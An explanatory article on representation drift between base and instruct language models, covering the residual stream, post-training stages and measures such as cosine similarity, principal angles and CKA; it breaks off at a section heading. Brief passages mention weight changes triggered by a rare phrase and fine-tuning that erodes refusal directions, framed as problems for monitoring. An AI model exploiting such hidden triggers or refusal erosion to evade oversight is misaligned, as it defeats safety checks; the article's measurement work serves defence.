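# Representation drift under instruction tuning and across fine-tuning stages

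## What instruction tuning does to a model and what representation drift means

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. They then train it further on requests and responses until it answers people, which produces an instruct model, also called a chat model. Post-training is all the training after the first phase. It changes what the model writes and also its activations, the numbers the network computes to produce each token. Representation drift is this change in activations.

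Given the request "How do I make a good cup of coffee?", a base model may continue the text as a web page would, with another question or a forum member's complaint about a grinder, while an instruct model gives directions. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that most research on post-training has judged models only by such outputs, without establishing what happens inside them.

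### The residual stream

In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, every token has a running list of numbers, a vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. It begins as the token's embedding, a fixed starting vector for that token. Then 32 layers follow, and each adds two things: the output of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of an MLP (a multilayer perceptron), which works on the one token's vector by itself. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives the step for the token at position $t$ and layer $\ell$ as

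$$r_t^{(\ell+1)} = r_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}.$$

This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. A layer "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a result. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary. The closer the match, the higher the probability the model assigns to that token coming next.

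In the coffee request, the vector at the question mark starts out as only the embedding of a question mark. Attention then adds information from "How" and "coffee", so some layers later the vector also reflects that the text is a question about a drink.

A direction is a vector in this space that is associated with a concept. Researchers often find one by subtracting the average activations of two groups of inputs. Du and colleagues run a model on true statements and on false ones ("The city of Seattle is in France"), average the activations for each group, and take the difference, which points from false towards true. Multiplying a new activation by that direction, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives a score for how strongly the model represents the statement as true. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions, much as a tabletop is a flat surface inside a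 room. An attention head typically works with a subspace of only 64 or 128 dimensions, so different heads can write to separate subspaces of the same stream without interfering with one another.

### From base model to instruct model

The usual order of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 went through this sequence, and its developers released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from each stage. The data differ a good deal between stages, as some invented examples show.

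A base model might train on a forum page where someone complains about sour coffee and three people disagree about the cause. It learns to predict every token on the page, no matter who wrote it.

In SFT, each training example pairs a request with a response to imitate. The coffee question, for example, comes with a short reply that recommends 60 grams of fresh grounds per litre of water just off the boil. Training raises the probability of each token in that reply.

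DPO trains on a request and two responses, one of which a rater has marked as better. For the coffee question, the preferred response gives the proportions, and the other praises the question for a paragraph. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other than it was before this stage began.

RLVR requires tasks whose answers a program can check, such as "A café uses 18 grams of coffee per cup. How many full cups does a kilogram make?" The model generates several attempts, the program compares each final number with 55, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The model learns from text it generates during training, whereas SFT, and usually DPO, use text that existed before training began.

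### What counts as drift

Representation drift is the change in a model's activations on fixed inputs between two checkpoints. To measure it, researchers run the same text through both checkpoints and compare the activation vectors at the same token and layer. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), for instance, uses one minus the cosine similarity between the two vectors, averaged over examples. The same procedure can track drift during training. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) sets aside 100 examples per task, records their activations at three layers before training, and runs them again after every 400 training samples.

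Drift is distinct from change in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts directly, and the two are not proportional. A small change to an early matrix feeds into every later layer. A weight change that matters only when a rare trigger phrase appears leaves the activations on ordinary text almost as they were, so a measurement on ordinary text would miss it. The measured amount of weight change also depends on which property of the weights is compared. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, with its instruct version. In one attention matrix from the middle of the network, the singular values (the factors by which the matrix stretches its inputs) are nearly the same before and after post-training. To tell such closely related models apart, the paper's method has to compare the directions in which the matrices stretch their inputs.

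The amount of drift can also be a poor guide to how much the outputs change. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny shift in the final vector can change the word that appears. A large shift may have no visible effect, because the residual stream affects the next token only through how well it matches the vocabulary vectors. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) concludes that if most directions in the stream align only weakly with those vectors, output tests will underestimate what happens in those directions.

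Differences in input cause the most trouble in practice, because an instruct model in use mostly processes a different kind of text from its base model. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this effect in Llama-3.1-70B. They sorted activations by each of eight quantities, such as how surprising the latest token was, and averaged them within each band of values. When the base and instruct models read the same web text, the averages pointed in broadly similar directions for seven of the quantities, with cosines between 0.33 and 0.74, while the cosine for the eighth was 0.07. When the instruct model read its own chat replies instead, all eight cosines against the base model were negative, between −0.06 and −0.38.

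Most of the apparent rotation in that second result came from the text rather than from post-training. G. and Lindsey kept the instruct model and the chat format fixed and changed only the source of the assistant's turns, which came from either the model itself or a smaller Qwen model. The activations still fell into nearly orthogonal subspaces, almost as far apart as before. A study that runs each model on its own answers will therefore report a lot of "drift" even where the two models would represent the same text the same way.

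Even with fixed inputs, a drift measurement holds only for the texts used, so the choice of texts matters. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) sensibly averages over factual, descriptive, instructional and conversational prompts.

### Why a model and its descendant share coordinates

Comparing two vectors entry by entry makes sense only if each entry plays the same role in both models, which is not the case when the models were trained separately from scratch. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the entire residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) lists other changes that preserve behaviour, such as reordering the neurons in an MLP or the heads in an attention block and adjusting the neighbouring matrices to match.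 Separate training runs start from different random weights, and nothing pushes them towards the same one of these equivalent arrangements.

*Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung et al., 2026) shows the effect in two image models with the same architecture but different training data. The models scored high on CKA, a similarity measure that ignores rotation, so they organised the images in much the same way. But the raw cosine similarity between their activations on the same image was extremely low, and it rose substantially after the researchers fitted the best rotation from one model to the other.

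A fine-tuned model, by contrast, starts as an exact copy of its parent, with zero drift, and every training step adjusts weights that already determine what each direction represents. Training could in principle rotate the stream, but it would have to rotate what every later layer reads to match, with no benefit. In fine-tuning runs on eight image tasks, Son and colleagues found that one minus the cosine between an activation and its original typically stayed below 0.4. That allows an angle of up to 53 degrees, which is a sizeable change, but two unrelated vectors in a space this large would be about 90 degrees apart.

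Language models show the same contrast. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) computed each model's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. The cosine similarity of these directions ranged from 0.68 to 0.93 between seven parent models and their SFT descendants, but averaged less than 0.01 in absolute value between independently trained models. Even related models can differ more, as the similarity was only about 0.3 between a pruned descendant of Llama-3.1-8B, with many of its weights removed, and other descendants of the same model.

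Du and colleagues ran a stricter test than cosine similarity. They took activations that the base model had computed for a true statement and pasted them into the instruct model while it processed a false one. The instruct model's output almost always shifted towards "true", so its later layers could still use the base model's representations. Pasting activations from the instruct model into the base model often failed, which suggests that post-training had also added new representations that the base model could not use.

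Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that single coordinates have a special role in practice, although they should have none if the stream can rotate freely. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales each coordinate's step separately. A few coordinates also have such large values that they can dominate a cosine. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), the raw cosine between the safety directions of one base model and its successor ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on how the data was split. The paper discards those figures and divides both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations before comparing directions.

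### Three ways a behaviour can change

Suppose the coffee request now gets an answer where it used to get more forum text. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, offer a compact way to state what may have happened inside. Near the data at hand, they approximate the probability of a behaviour as

$$p \approx \sigma\big(\beta^{\top}[z + \tau]\big), \qquad z = U^{\top}\phi.$$

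Here $\phi$ is the standardised activation, $U$ is the subspace associated with the behaviour, and $z$ is the activation's position in that subspace. The readout consists of $\beta$, the weight that later layers give to this position, and $\tau$, which sets the threshold. The function $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. Training can move the subspace, change where activations fall within it (its occupancy), or alter the readout.

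In this example with invented numbers, axis A of the stream represents how strongly the text so far calls for a direct answer, and axis B is unused. In the base model, the coffee request has a value of 1 on axis A, with $\beta = 2$ and $\tau = -2$.

| Model | Position on A, B | Readout | Probability of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1, 0 | reads A, τ = −2 | 0.12 |
| Subspace moves | 0, 3 | reads B, τ = −2 | 0.88 |
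| Occupancy shifts | 3, 0 | reads A, τ = −2 | 0.88 |
| Readout changes | 1, 0 | reads A, τ = 0 | 0.88 |

The answer rate rises from 12 to 88 per cent in all three tuned models, so they can be distinguished only by their activations. When the subspace moves, the vector turns through a right angle, and a probe (a small classifier, here fitted to the base model's axis A) falls from 1 to 0 even though the model now answers more often. When occupancy shifts, the probe rises from 1 to 3, in line with the higher answer rate. The cosine stays the same because it ignores length, though in a real stream, with thousands of other entries, it would change a little. When the readout changes, the probe and the cosine both stay the same at this layer, and the difference appears only in later layers.

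*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) gives an example of a changed readout. It studies backtracking, where a model breaks off a line of reasoning and revises it. The researchers extracted a direction from the base model's activations, and adding it to the reasoning model's residual stream during generation reliably caused backtracking. Adding the same direction to the base model never did, and neither did adding a direction extracted from the reasoning model. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, so the subspace had probably tilted somewhat too. Real training can mix all three kinds of change.

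### What activations alone might reveal

The practical question is whether someone could tell from the activations alone that a model's behaviour has changed or is about to change. Behavioural tests cover only the prompts somebody thought to write, while researchers can record activations on any text.

One encouraging case comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which examines 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow topic, such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking cakes. The researchers averaged the difference between tuned and original activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. When they added this difference to the tuned model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its tuning data. An AI agent with access to these results identified the broad purpose of the tuning more than twice as well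 as agents that could only question the models, and the specific details over 30 times better.

The effects of chat tuning may be much harder to read. The researchers suspect that the traces of narrow tuning are a form of overfitting to uniform data, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the tuning set removed most of them. They warn that narrowly tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models tuned on the broad mixture of data that turns a base model into an assistant.

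Drift left by past training also doesn't necessarily predict what will happen to a model later. *The Geometric Canary* reports correlations above 0.92 between its measures of drift and loss of accuracy, but such correlations don't show whether the drift comes first. To serve as a warning, drift would have to appear at a checkpoint where the model still answers its test prompts as before.

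## How drift is measured

To measure drift, researchers run the base model and the tuned model on the same $n$ texts and record activations at one layer and one token position. The base model's activations form a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows, one per text, and $d$ columns, one per dimension. The tuned model's activations form a matrix $Y$ of the same size. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so 1,000 texts give about four million numbers per model at each layer. A drift measure reduces the two matrices to one or a few numbers, and the result depends heavily on which information it discards.

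### Averages, directions and class separation

The simplest measure is the distance between the average rows of the two tables, $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$:

$$D = \lVert \mu_Y - \mu_X \rVert_2.$$

This distance grows when training pushes all the inputs the same way, but it stays at zero when half of them move one way and the other half move equally far the opposite way, even though every activation has changed. The scale of activations also differs between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas the largest in Llama-3-8B reached 30 to 40. A raw distance of 20 therefore means little unless divided by the typical length or spread of the base model's activations.

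The next measure concerns one concept, such as truth or refusal. Researchers compute the concept's direction in the base model, $v$, and again in the tuned model, $v'$, and take the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(v, v') = \frac{v^\top v'}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert v' \rVert}.$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The measure does not depend on length, so a vector that shrinks to a tenth of its original length without changing direction still scores 1 against the original.

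Sampling error lowers the cosine between two estimates of a vector even without drift. Suppose each estimate is the same true vector, of length 1, plus its own random error of length 0.5. In a high-dimensional space, the errors are nearly perpendicular to the true vector and to each other, so the cosine is about 0.8. The cosine between two estimates from separate halves of the base model's data shows how high the cosine could be without drift.

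The other end of the scale is the cosine expected by chance. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have an average cosine of 0, with a typical deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 1/64 or about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of 0.3 is 19 times that deviation, so the two directions are almost certainly related. But the direction has still changed a lot. The old and new directions are 73 degrees apart, and a probe that still uses the old one registers only 30 per cent of any movement along the new one.

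The figure of 1/64 assumes that directions spread evenly over all the dimensions, which is doubtful for language models. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that one to five dimensions accounted for most of the variability in similarity scores between tokens. In many cases, removing a single dimension completely changed which tokens counted as similar. If concept directions vary within only 25 dimensions, unrelated ones will typically have cosines of about 0.2, so a cosine of 0.3 is unremarkable. A safer way to estimate the chance level is to shuffle the class labels separately for each model, recompute both directions, and repeat this many times to see how widely the cosines spread. *All Bark and No Bite* also recommends standardising each dimension before any comparison.

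A concept can also become harder to read along a direction that has not moved. To detect this, researchers compare the gap between two classes with the scatter inside each class. With class averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and a within-class covariance $\Sigma$, the separation and its ratio across training are

$$G = (\mu_1 - \mu_0)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_1 - \mu_0), \qquad R = \frac{G_{\text{after}}}{G_{\text{before}}}.$$

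Along a single direction, $G$ is the squared gap between the averages divided by the variance. If false statements average 0 and true ones average 2 in the base model, with a standard deviation of 1, then $G = 4$. If the averages after training are 0 and 3 but the standard deviation has risen to 3, then $G = 1$ and $R = 0.25$, even though the averages are further apart.

If instead both classes shift up by 5, $R$ stays at 1, but a classifier with its threshold still at 1 will label nearly every statement true. $\Sigma$ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions, so Wang and colleagues blend it with a multiple of the identity matrix, at a weight of 0.1. Their own ratio, anchored Fisher retention, is the tuned model's separation inside the base model's subspace divided by its separation inside a newly estimated subspace.

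### Principal angles and projector overlap

When a behaviour involves several directions, researchers compare subspaces. The standard method is from Björck and Golub's *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces* (1973). The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between the vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on until one subspace has no dimensions left.

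Nobody has to carry out the search. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, Björck and Golub prove that the singular value decomposition of a small matrix gives all the angles at once:

$$Q_A^\top Q_B = Y C Z^\top, \qquad C = \mathrm{diag}(\cos\theta_1, \ldots, \cos\theta_k).$$

Here is a case small enough to do by hand. The vectors $e_1$ and $e_2$ span the base subspace, while $e_1$ and $\cos 30^\circ\, e_2 + \sin 30^\circ\, e_3$ span the tuned one. Multiplying the bases gives

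$$Q_A^\top Q_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.866 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix is already diagonal, so its singular values are 1 and 0.866 and the angles are 0° and 30°. The two planes share the line along $e_1$ and are tilted 30° apart around it.

Projector overlap condenses the angles into their average squared cosine. With $P_A = Q_A Q_A^\top$, the matrix that projects any vector onto the first subspace, and $P_B$ for the second,

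$$S = \frac{1}{k}\,\mathrm{tr}(P_A P_B) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \cos^2\theta_i.$$

In the example, $S = (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875$. Papers use several other summaries, and the same tilt looks larger or smaller depending on the choice:

| Summary of the example | Value |
|---|---|
| Projector overlap | 0.875 |
| Largest angle | 30° |
| Mean angle | 15° |
| Projection distance, $\sqrt{\sum \sin^2\theta_i}$ | 0.5 |
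| One minus the mean cosine | 0.067 |

These numbers don't measure the effect on behaviour, which depends on the directions that later layers read. Nothing changes for layers that read $e_1$, but for layers that read $e_2$, an activation that used to lie 2 units along $e_2$ now lies 2 units along the tilted direction, so the old readout gives 1.73. If training instead swaps the concepts carried by $e_1$ and $e_2$, the plane stays the same and the overlap is 1, but every fixed readout picks up the wrong concept.

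Overlap also does not show whether the tuned model's activations still enter the old subspace. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) measures the two separately. It projects the tuned model's activations onto the original model's refusal subspace, and it also estimates a new refusal subspace from the tuned model and compares it with the original. The refusal subspace could stay the same while activations stop entering it, and only the projection would reveal that change.

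The chance level for overlap is $k/d$. A random $k$-dimensional subspace favours no direction, so its projection matrix averages out to $(k/d)I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Putting that into the formula gives

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{1}{k}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(P_A \cdot \frac{k}{d} I\right) = \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{k}{d}\cdot k = \frac{k}{d}.$$

Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space overlap by 0.0024 on average. But the relevant $d$ is the size of the space in which the comparison takes place, which can be far smaller than the residual stream. Wang and colleagues' study of repetitive text in Llama-3.1-8B compares subspaces within 26 selected MLP coordinates, where two random five-dimensional subspaces would overlap by 0.19 on average.

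Researchers often choose the $k$ directions along which activations vary most. When the directions ranked $k$ and $k+1$ account for nearly equal variance, a few extra texts can swap them, and the last angle may jump to 90° without any training. Very small angles are hard to recover from their cosines, which barely change near 0°. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the cosine of any angle below about 3.5° rounds to exactly 1. Björck and Golub recommend computing the sines of small angles instead, and converting the activations to a more precise format first also helps.

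### Angles between weight matrices

The same calculation also works on weights, where it needs no input text. The singular value decomposition $W = U\Sigma V^\top$ splits a weight matrix into output directions (the columns of $U$), input directions (the columns of $V$) and the strengths that link them (the singular values, which $\Sigma$ now holds). Comparing the columns of $U$ before and after training gives the rotation of the output directions, and comparing the columns of $V$ gives the rotation of the input directions.

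Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, used singular values and principal angles to measure drift in Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B after SFT on an arithmetic card game and after the reinforcement learning that followed. The singular values of the attention matrices they examined changed by no more than about 0.005. For one MLP matrix in the first layer, the principal angles began at 25 to 30 degrees and rose towards 90, and the curves for SFT and reinforcement learning were almost identical.

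Those angles are hard to interpret because the researchers kept all the singular vectors. In the Llama model, this matrix has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns, so its output directions span a 4,096-dimensional subspace of a 14,336-dimensional space. Two random subspaces of that size have principal angles running from about 25° to 90°. If the reported angles come from the Llama matrix, they cover the same range as the angles between two unrelated matrices, so they are a poor measure of how far training rotated this one. The angles are also uninformative for a square matrix of full rank, because its singular vectors span the whole space before and after training, which makes every angle 0°.

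The study's intervention is better evidence that the directions of the singular vectors matter. Restoring the original singular vectors for the top 20 per cent of singular values recovered 70 to 80 per cent of performance on a variant of the game with changed card values.

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a penalty during SFT for changing how each weight matrix acts between its top 768 singular vectors. With this penalty, hidden states stayed closer to the base model's than they did under ordinary SFT, so rotation in the weights and drift in the activations are connected.

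A weight angle describes what a matrix would do to any input, including inputs that never occur, while an activation angle describes where particular texts end up after passing through every layer up to that point. If someone trains only layers 1 to 10, the weight angles at layer 20 are exactly zero, but the activations there can drift a long way.

### Centred kernel alignment

Cosines and principal angles rely on the two models sharing coordinates. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, wanted a measure for separately trained networks, which share none. Their solution, CKA, first compares the inputs with one another inside each model. The matrix $XX^\top$ holds the dot product of every pair of rows, so it records which texts the base model represents alike, and $YY^\top$ does the same for the tuned model. CKA measures how well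 these two patterns match. In the linear version that nearly everyone uses, one subtracts each column's average and computes

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Rotating all the activations together leaves the CKA score at 1. *POUR* (2025) includes the proof. If $Y = XR$ for a rotation $R$, then $YY^\top = XRR^\top X^\top = XX^\top$. Multiplying all the activations by the same constant also leaves the score unchanged.

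Kornblith and colleagues deliberately made CKA sensitive to uneven stretching and shearing of the space. Some earlier measures ignored any such change that was invertible, and the paper proves that these measures can't distinguish between representations with at least as many dimensions as there are examples. They would be useless for comparing 4,096-dimensional representations of 1,000 texts. CKA, by contrast, correctly matched corresponding layers in separately trained networks.

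Because CKA ignores rotation, though, it can miss important changes between a base model and its descendant. Suppose a true statement has activation $(1, 0)$, a false one has $(-1, 0)$, and a readout returns the first coordinate, giving 1 and −1. Rotating both activations by 90 degrees gives $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. The dot products between the texts are unchanged, so CKA is still 1, but the readout now returns 0 for both. CKA would also be 1 if the later layers had rotated to match, in which case the model would work exactly as before. A high CKA score therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on the base model still works.

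### Criticisms of CKA

With few texts, CKA is high even for unrelated data. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random matrices. When both have $d$ columns and $n$ rows, it simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{d}{d + n + 1}.$$

At 4,096 dimensions, the chance level is 0.98 with 100 texts, 0.80 with 1,000 and 0.29 with 10,000. The chance level is this high because the diagonal of $XX^\top$ contains the dot product of each text's activations with themselves, which is always positive in both models. Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer dimensions than random ones, which lowers the chance level by an amount that varies from layer to layer.

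Murphy and colleagues tested the problem by using CKA to compare image networks with recordings of brain activity from people looking at the same pictures. Pairing the recordings with the wrong pictures barely changed the ordinary CKA score. A debiased version, which corrects for the diagonal of the similarity matrices, fell to zero as it should. For one of the two recording methods, the debiased score showed no alignment even with the correct pairing. Studies that report CKA on a few hundred prompts should use the debiased version and include a shuffled control.

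A few unusual points can push the score the other way. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, copy a set of activations and move some of the points a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x \rVert^2}} \cdot \sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}.$$

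Here $\rho$ is the share of points in the group $S$, which stays fixed while the other points move, $\bar{x}_S$ is that group's average activation, and the denominator is the average squared length of all the activations. $d_{\text{eff}}$ estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively use (RankMe is another such estimate). Because CKA centres the data, moving one point away from the rest is equivalent to moving the rest away from it. If a single point of average length among 1,000 moves and the effective dimension is 25, the limit is 0.005, even though the other 999 points have not moved.

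Moving a whole class also lowers CKA. Davari and colleagues took the last hidden layer of a small image classifier and shifted the representations of part of the data in a direction that crossed no class boundary. CKA fell to nearly zero, but the same linear classifier still classified both the original and shifted representations with over 90 per cent accuracy. Instruction tuning could plausibly cause a similar shift. If it added a constant vector to the representations of harmful requests only, CKA would fall even though harmful and harmless requests had become easier to separate.

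One way around this is to compare only which inputs are near each other. Alongside CKA, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports the overlap between each input's five nearest neighbours in two models. This score doesn't change when a distant cluster moves further away. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes a compromise that applies the CKA formula only to pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. However, neighbour scores miss changes in the large-scale arrangement of the clusters.

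Individual dimensions can also dominate CKA. In models with very large activations, *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that one or two components held 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in the middle layers. Suppose one dimension is identical in both models and has 30 times the standard deviation of each of the other 4,095, which are unrelated between the models. With plenty of texts, CKA is still 0.995, so almost the entire representation could drift unnoticed.

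*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses CKA to compare activations on clean inputs with activations on altered versions of them. Before computing the score, it deletes from both sets the five dimensions that vary most on the clean inputs. It is less clear whether such dimensions matter to the model. *All Bark and No Bite* found that they handled minor matters such as punctuation and did not drive the behaviour of the models it studied. But *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) attributes the extreme dimensions in the last layer of many newer models to a useful heuristic of predicting frequent words. It seems best to report the score both with and without these dimensions.

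Training can also change CKA deliberately while leaving a model's behaviour nearly the same. Davari and colleagues trained an image classifier to keep its outputs while making its chart of CKA between layers look like a Christmas tree, a carrot or a sword. Accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the original 85.9 per cent. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that training language models to have low CKA with one another lowered the score but left their predictions much the same. Ordinary fine-tuning does not target CKA, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of these distortions may never occur in many applications. Even so, a fall in CKA cannot be treated as a measure of behavioural change without further evidence.

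### What a sound comparison needs

Both models must receive the same tokens, and the comparison must match them position by position. This is easy to get wrong with an instruct model because its chat format adds marker tokens around the request. If only one model receives the markers, the request's tokens shift position, and the comparison pairs representations of different tokens. *How Perturbations Propagate* has this problem with altered inputs that split into different tokens from the originals, so the CKA scores for those inputs mix the effect of the new tokens with real changes in representation.

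Whether two models look similar can depend on which token positions are compared. Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct to translate between English and four Indian languages. They compared the English-to-Tamil model with its counterparts for Hindi, Bengali and Telugu at the final layer. The average CKA was 0.97 on the tokens of the English source sentence but 0.12 on the tokens of the translation. Measurements on the prompt alone would have suggested that the models were nearly interchangeable. Comparing neuron activity would also have missed the difference, since across the middle and upper layers the models activated the same neurons at almost the same rates, with cosines typically above 0.98.

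Drift measurements need to control for activation length. If training makes every activation twice as long, distances and projections double with no change in direction. Many transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each block processes it, so the doubling may have little effect on the output. Asif and Amiri therefore report both the length of an activation's projection onto the refusal subspace and the cosine between the activation and that projection. If only the projection length changes, the cause is a change in activation length.

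Researchers should fit a direction on one set of texts and measure it on another. Otherwise, the direction may separate the classes only by chance, a risk that is greatest in high dimensions. For example, if 200 random vectors have 4,096 independent entries, each with a standard deviation of 1, and half the vectors are labeled "harmful" at random, the two class averages will lie about 9 units apart. Along the line joining those averages, the classes appear perfectly separated, at about 9 standard deviations apart, but the separation disappears on new vectors. Researchers who fit a new direction at every checkpoint and test it on the same texts can therefore find a spurious concept every time.

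Even a real difference should be reported with an error margin. *Convergence Without Understanding* compares 14 models (91 pairs) and resamples them 1,000 times to obtain 95 per cent intervals. For its key comparisons, it also uses permutation tests, which repeatedly shuffle the data to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large.

The last requirement is a benign fine-tune for comparison, because almost any training moves activations. Suppose a model's refusal direction has a cosine of 0.80 with its original after training on insecure code, and researchers train a second copy on cooking questions with the same learning rate and number of examples and steps. If the second copy's cosine is 0.81, nearly all the drift comes from fine-tuning in general. If it is 0.97, the insecure code is the likely cause, and it makes sense to check whether the model trained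 on it has also begun to refuse less often.

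## Which layers change between a base model and its instruct version

Researchers repeat these comparisons at every layer to see where tuning changes the network. Early results came from BERT, a 12-layer Google model that developers fine-tuned for one task at a time. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) compared each layer before and after fine-tuning, using a measure related to CKA that correlates the pairwise similarities between tokens in the two models. The changes were mostly in the top layers. After training to judge whether one sentence follows from another, BERT's second-to-last layer still had a similarity score of 0.84 with the original. Layers up to 7 changed little after training to answer questions about a passage, while training to parse grammar changed the model from layer 4 or 5 upwards.

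Merchant and colleagues also froze the lower layers during training to check which layers needed to change. On the sentence-pair task, accuracy dropped significantly only when they froze the last two layers as well. Even the top layers kept much of their original structure. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) found correlations above 0.5 between the higher layers and their original versions.

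Each copy of BERT learned one narrow task, whereas an instruct model has to handle almost any request, which might require deeper changes.

### The sharp drop in the last layers

Zhao, Gong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in current chat models in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (ACL 2026). They wanted instruct models trained by SFT alone, so that preference optimisation would not affect the result, and chose Mistral-7B and four sizes of OLMo2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each base model and its SFT version on 1,000 examples from each of seven test sets, including school mathematics, Wikipedia text and instructions. They averaged the token vectors for each example into one vector, and compared the models at every layer using CKA, cosine similarity and the distance between average activations.

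In the 64-layer OLMo2-32B, CKA between the base and instruct versions stays above 0.98 up to layer 56, then falls to about 0.94 at the last layer. The distance between their averages is below 1 for most of the network but exceeds 12 within the last five layers. The other models follow the same general pattern.

With 1,000 texts and the 5,120 dimensions of OLMo2-32B, random matrices have a CKA of about 0.84 by chance, so the exact size of the drop to 0.94 is hard to interpret.

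Activations grow towards the end of the network in both models, and the largest singular value of the activation matrix rises above 500 in the last fifth of the layers. Part of the increase in distance from 1 to 12 may therefore be a change of scale. Cosine similarity falls in these layers, so the directions of the activations change too.

Similarity inevitably falls somewhat with depth because each layer adds to the residual stream, so the activation at layer 60 includes the changes from all earlier layers. If every layer contributed an independent change of the same size, total drift would grow with the square root of depth and rise by only 4 per cent between layers 59 and 64. Accumulation of this kind therefore can't explain the sudden jump.

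A better explanation is that the last layers turn the residual stream into a prediction of the next token, and SFT changes what that prediction should be. Zhao, Gong and colleagues tried to read the prediction directly from each layer of OLMo2-32B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, accuracy was below 5 per cent for the first 50 layers and then rose to 60 per cent within the last 14.

When the researchers fine-tuned OLMo2-13B on a separate dataset, the change in its attention weights also grew with depth, from about 0.05 in the early layers to more than 0.10 in the last. Across layers, this change correlated at −0.79 with the cosine similarity between base and tuned activations. But both quantities trend with depth, so they would correlate strongly even if neither affected the other. The researchers suggest that early layers change less because the training signal weakens as it travels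 back from the output. However, the residual stream gives the signal a direct route to the early layers, which should limit this effect.

How widely the late layers change also depends on the model and the measure. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) correlates measurements of emotion representations in Google's Gemma 2 models before and after tuning. The difference grows with depth, but in the 27-billion-parameter model the late rise comes entirely from the last two layers. Without them, the final third of the network changes less than the first third. The average shift in activations in the same models doesn't grow steadily with depth.

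### Whether the last layers do the work

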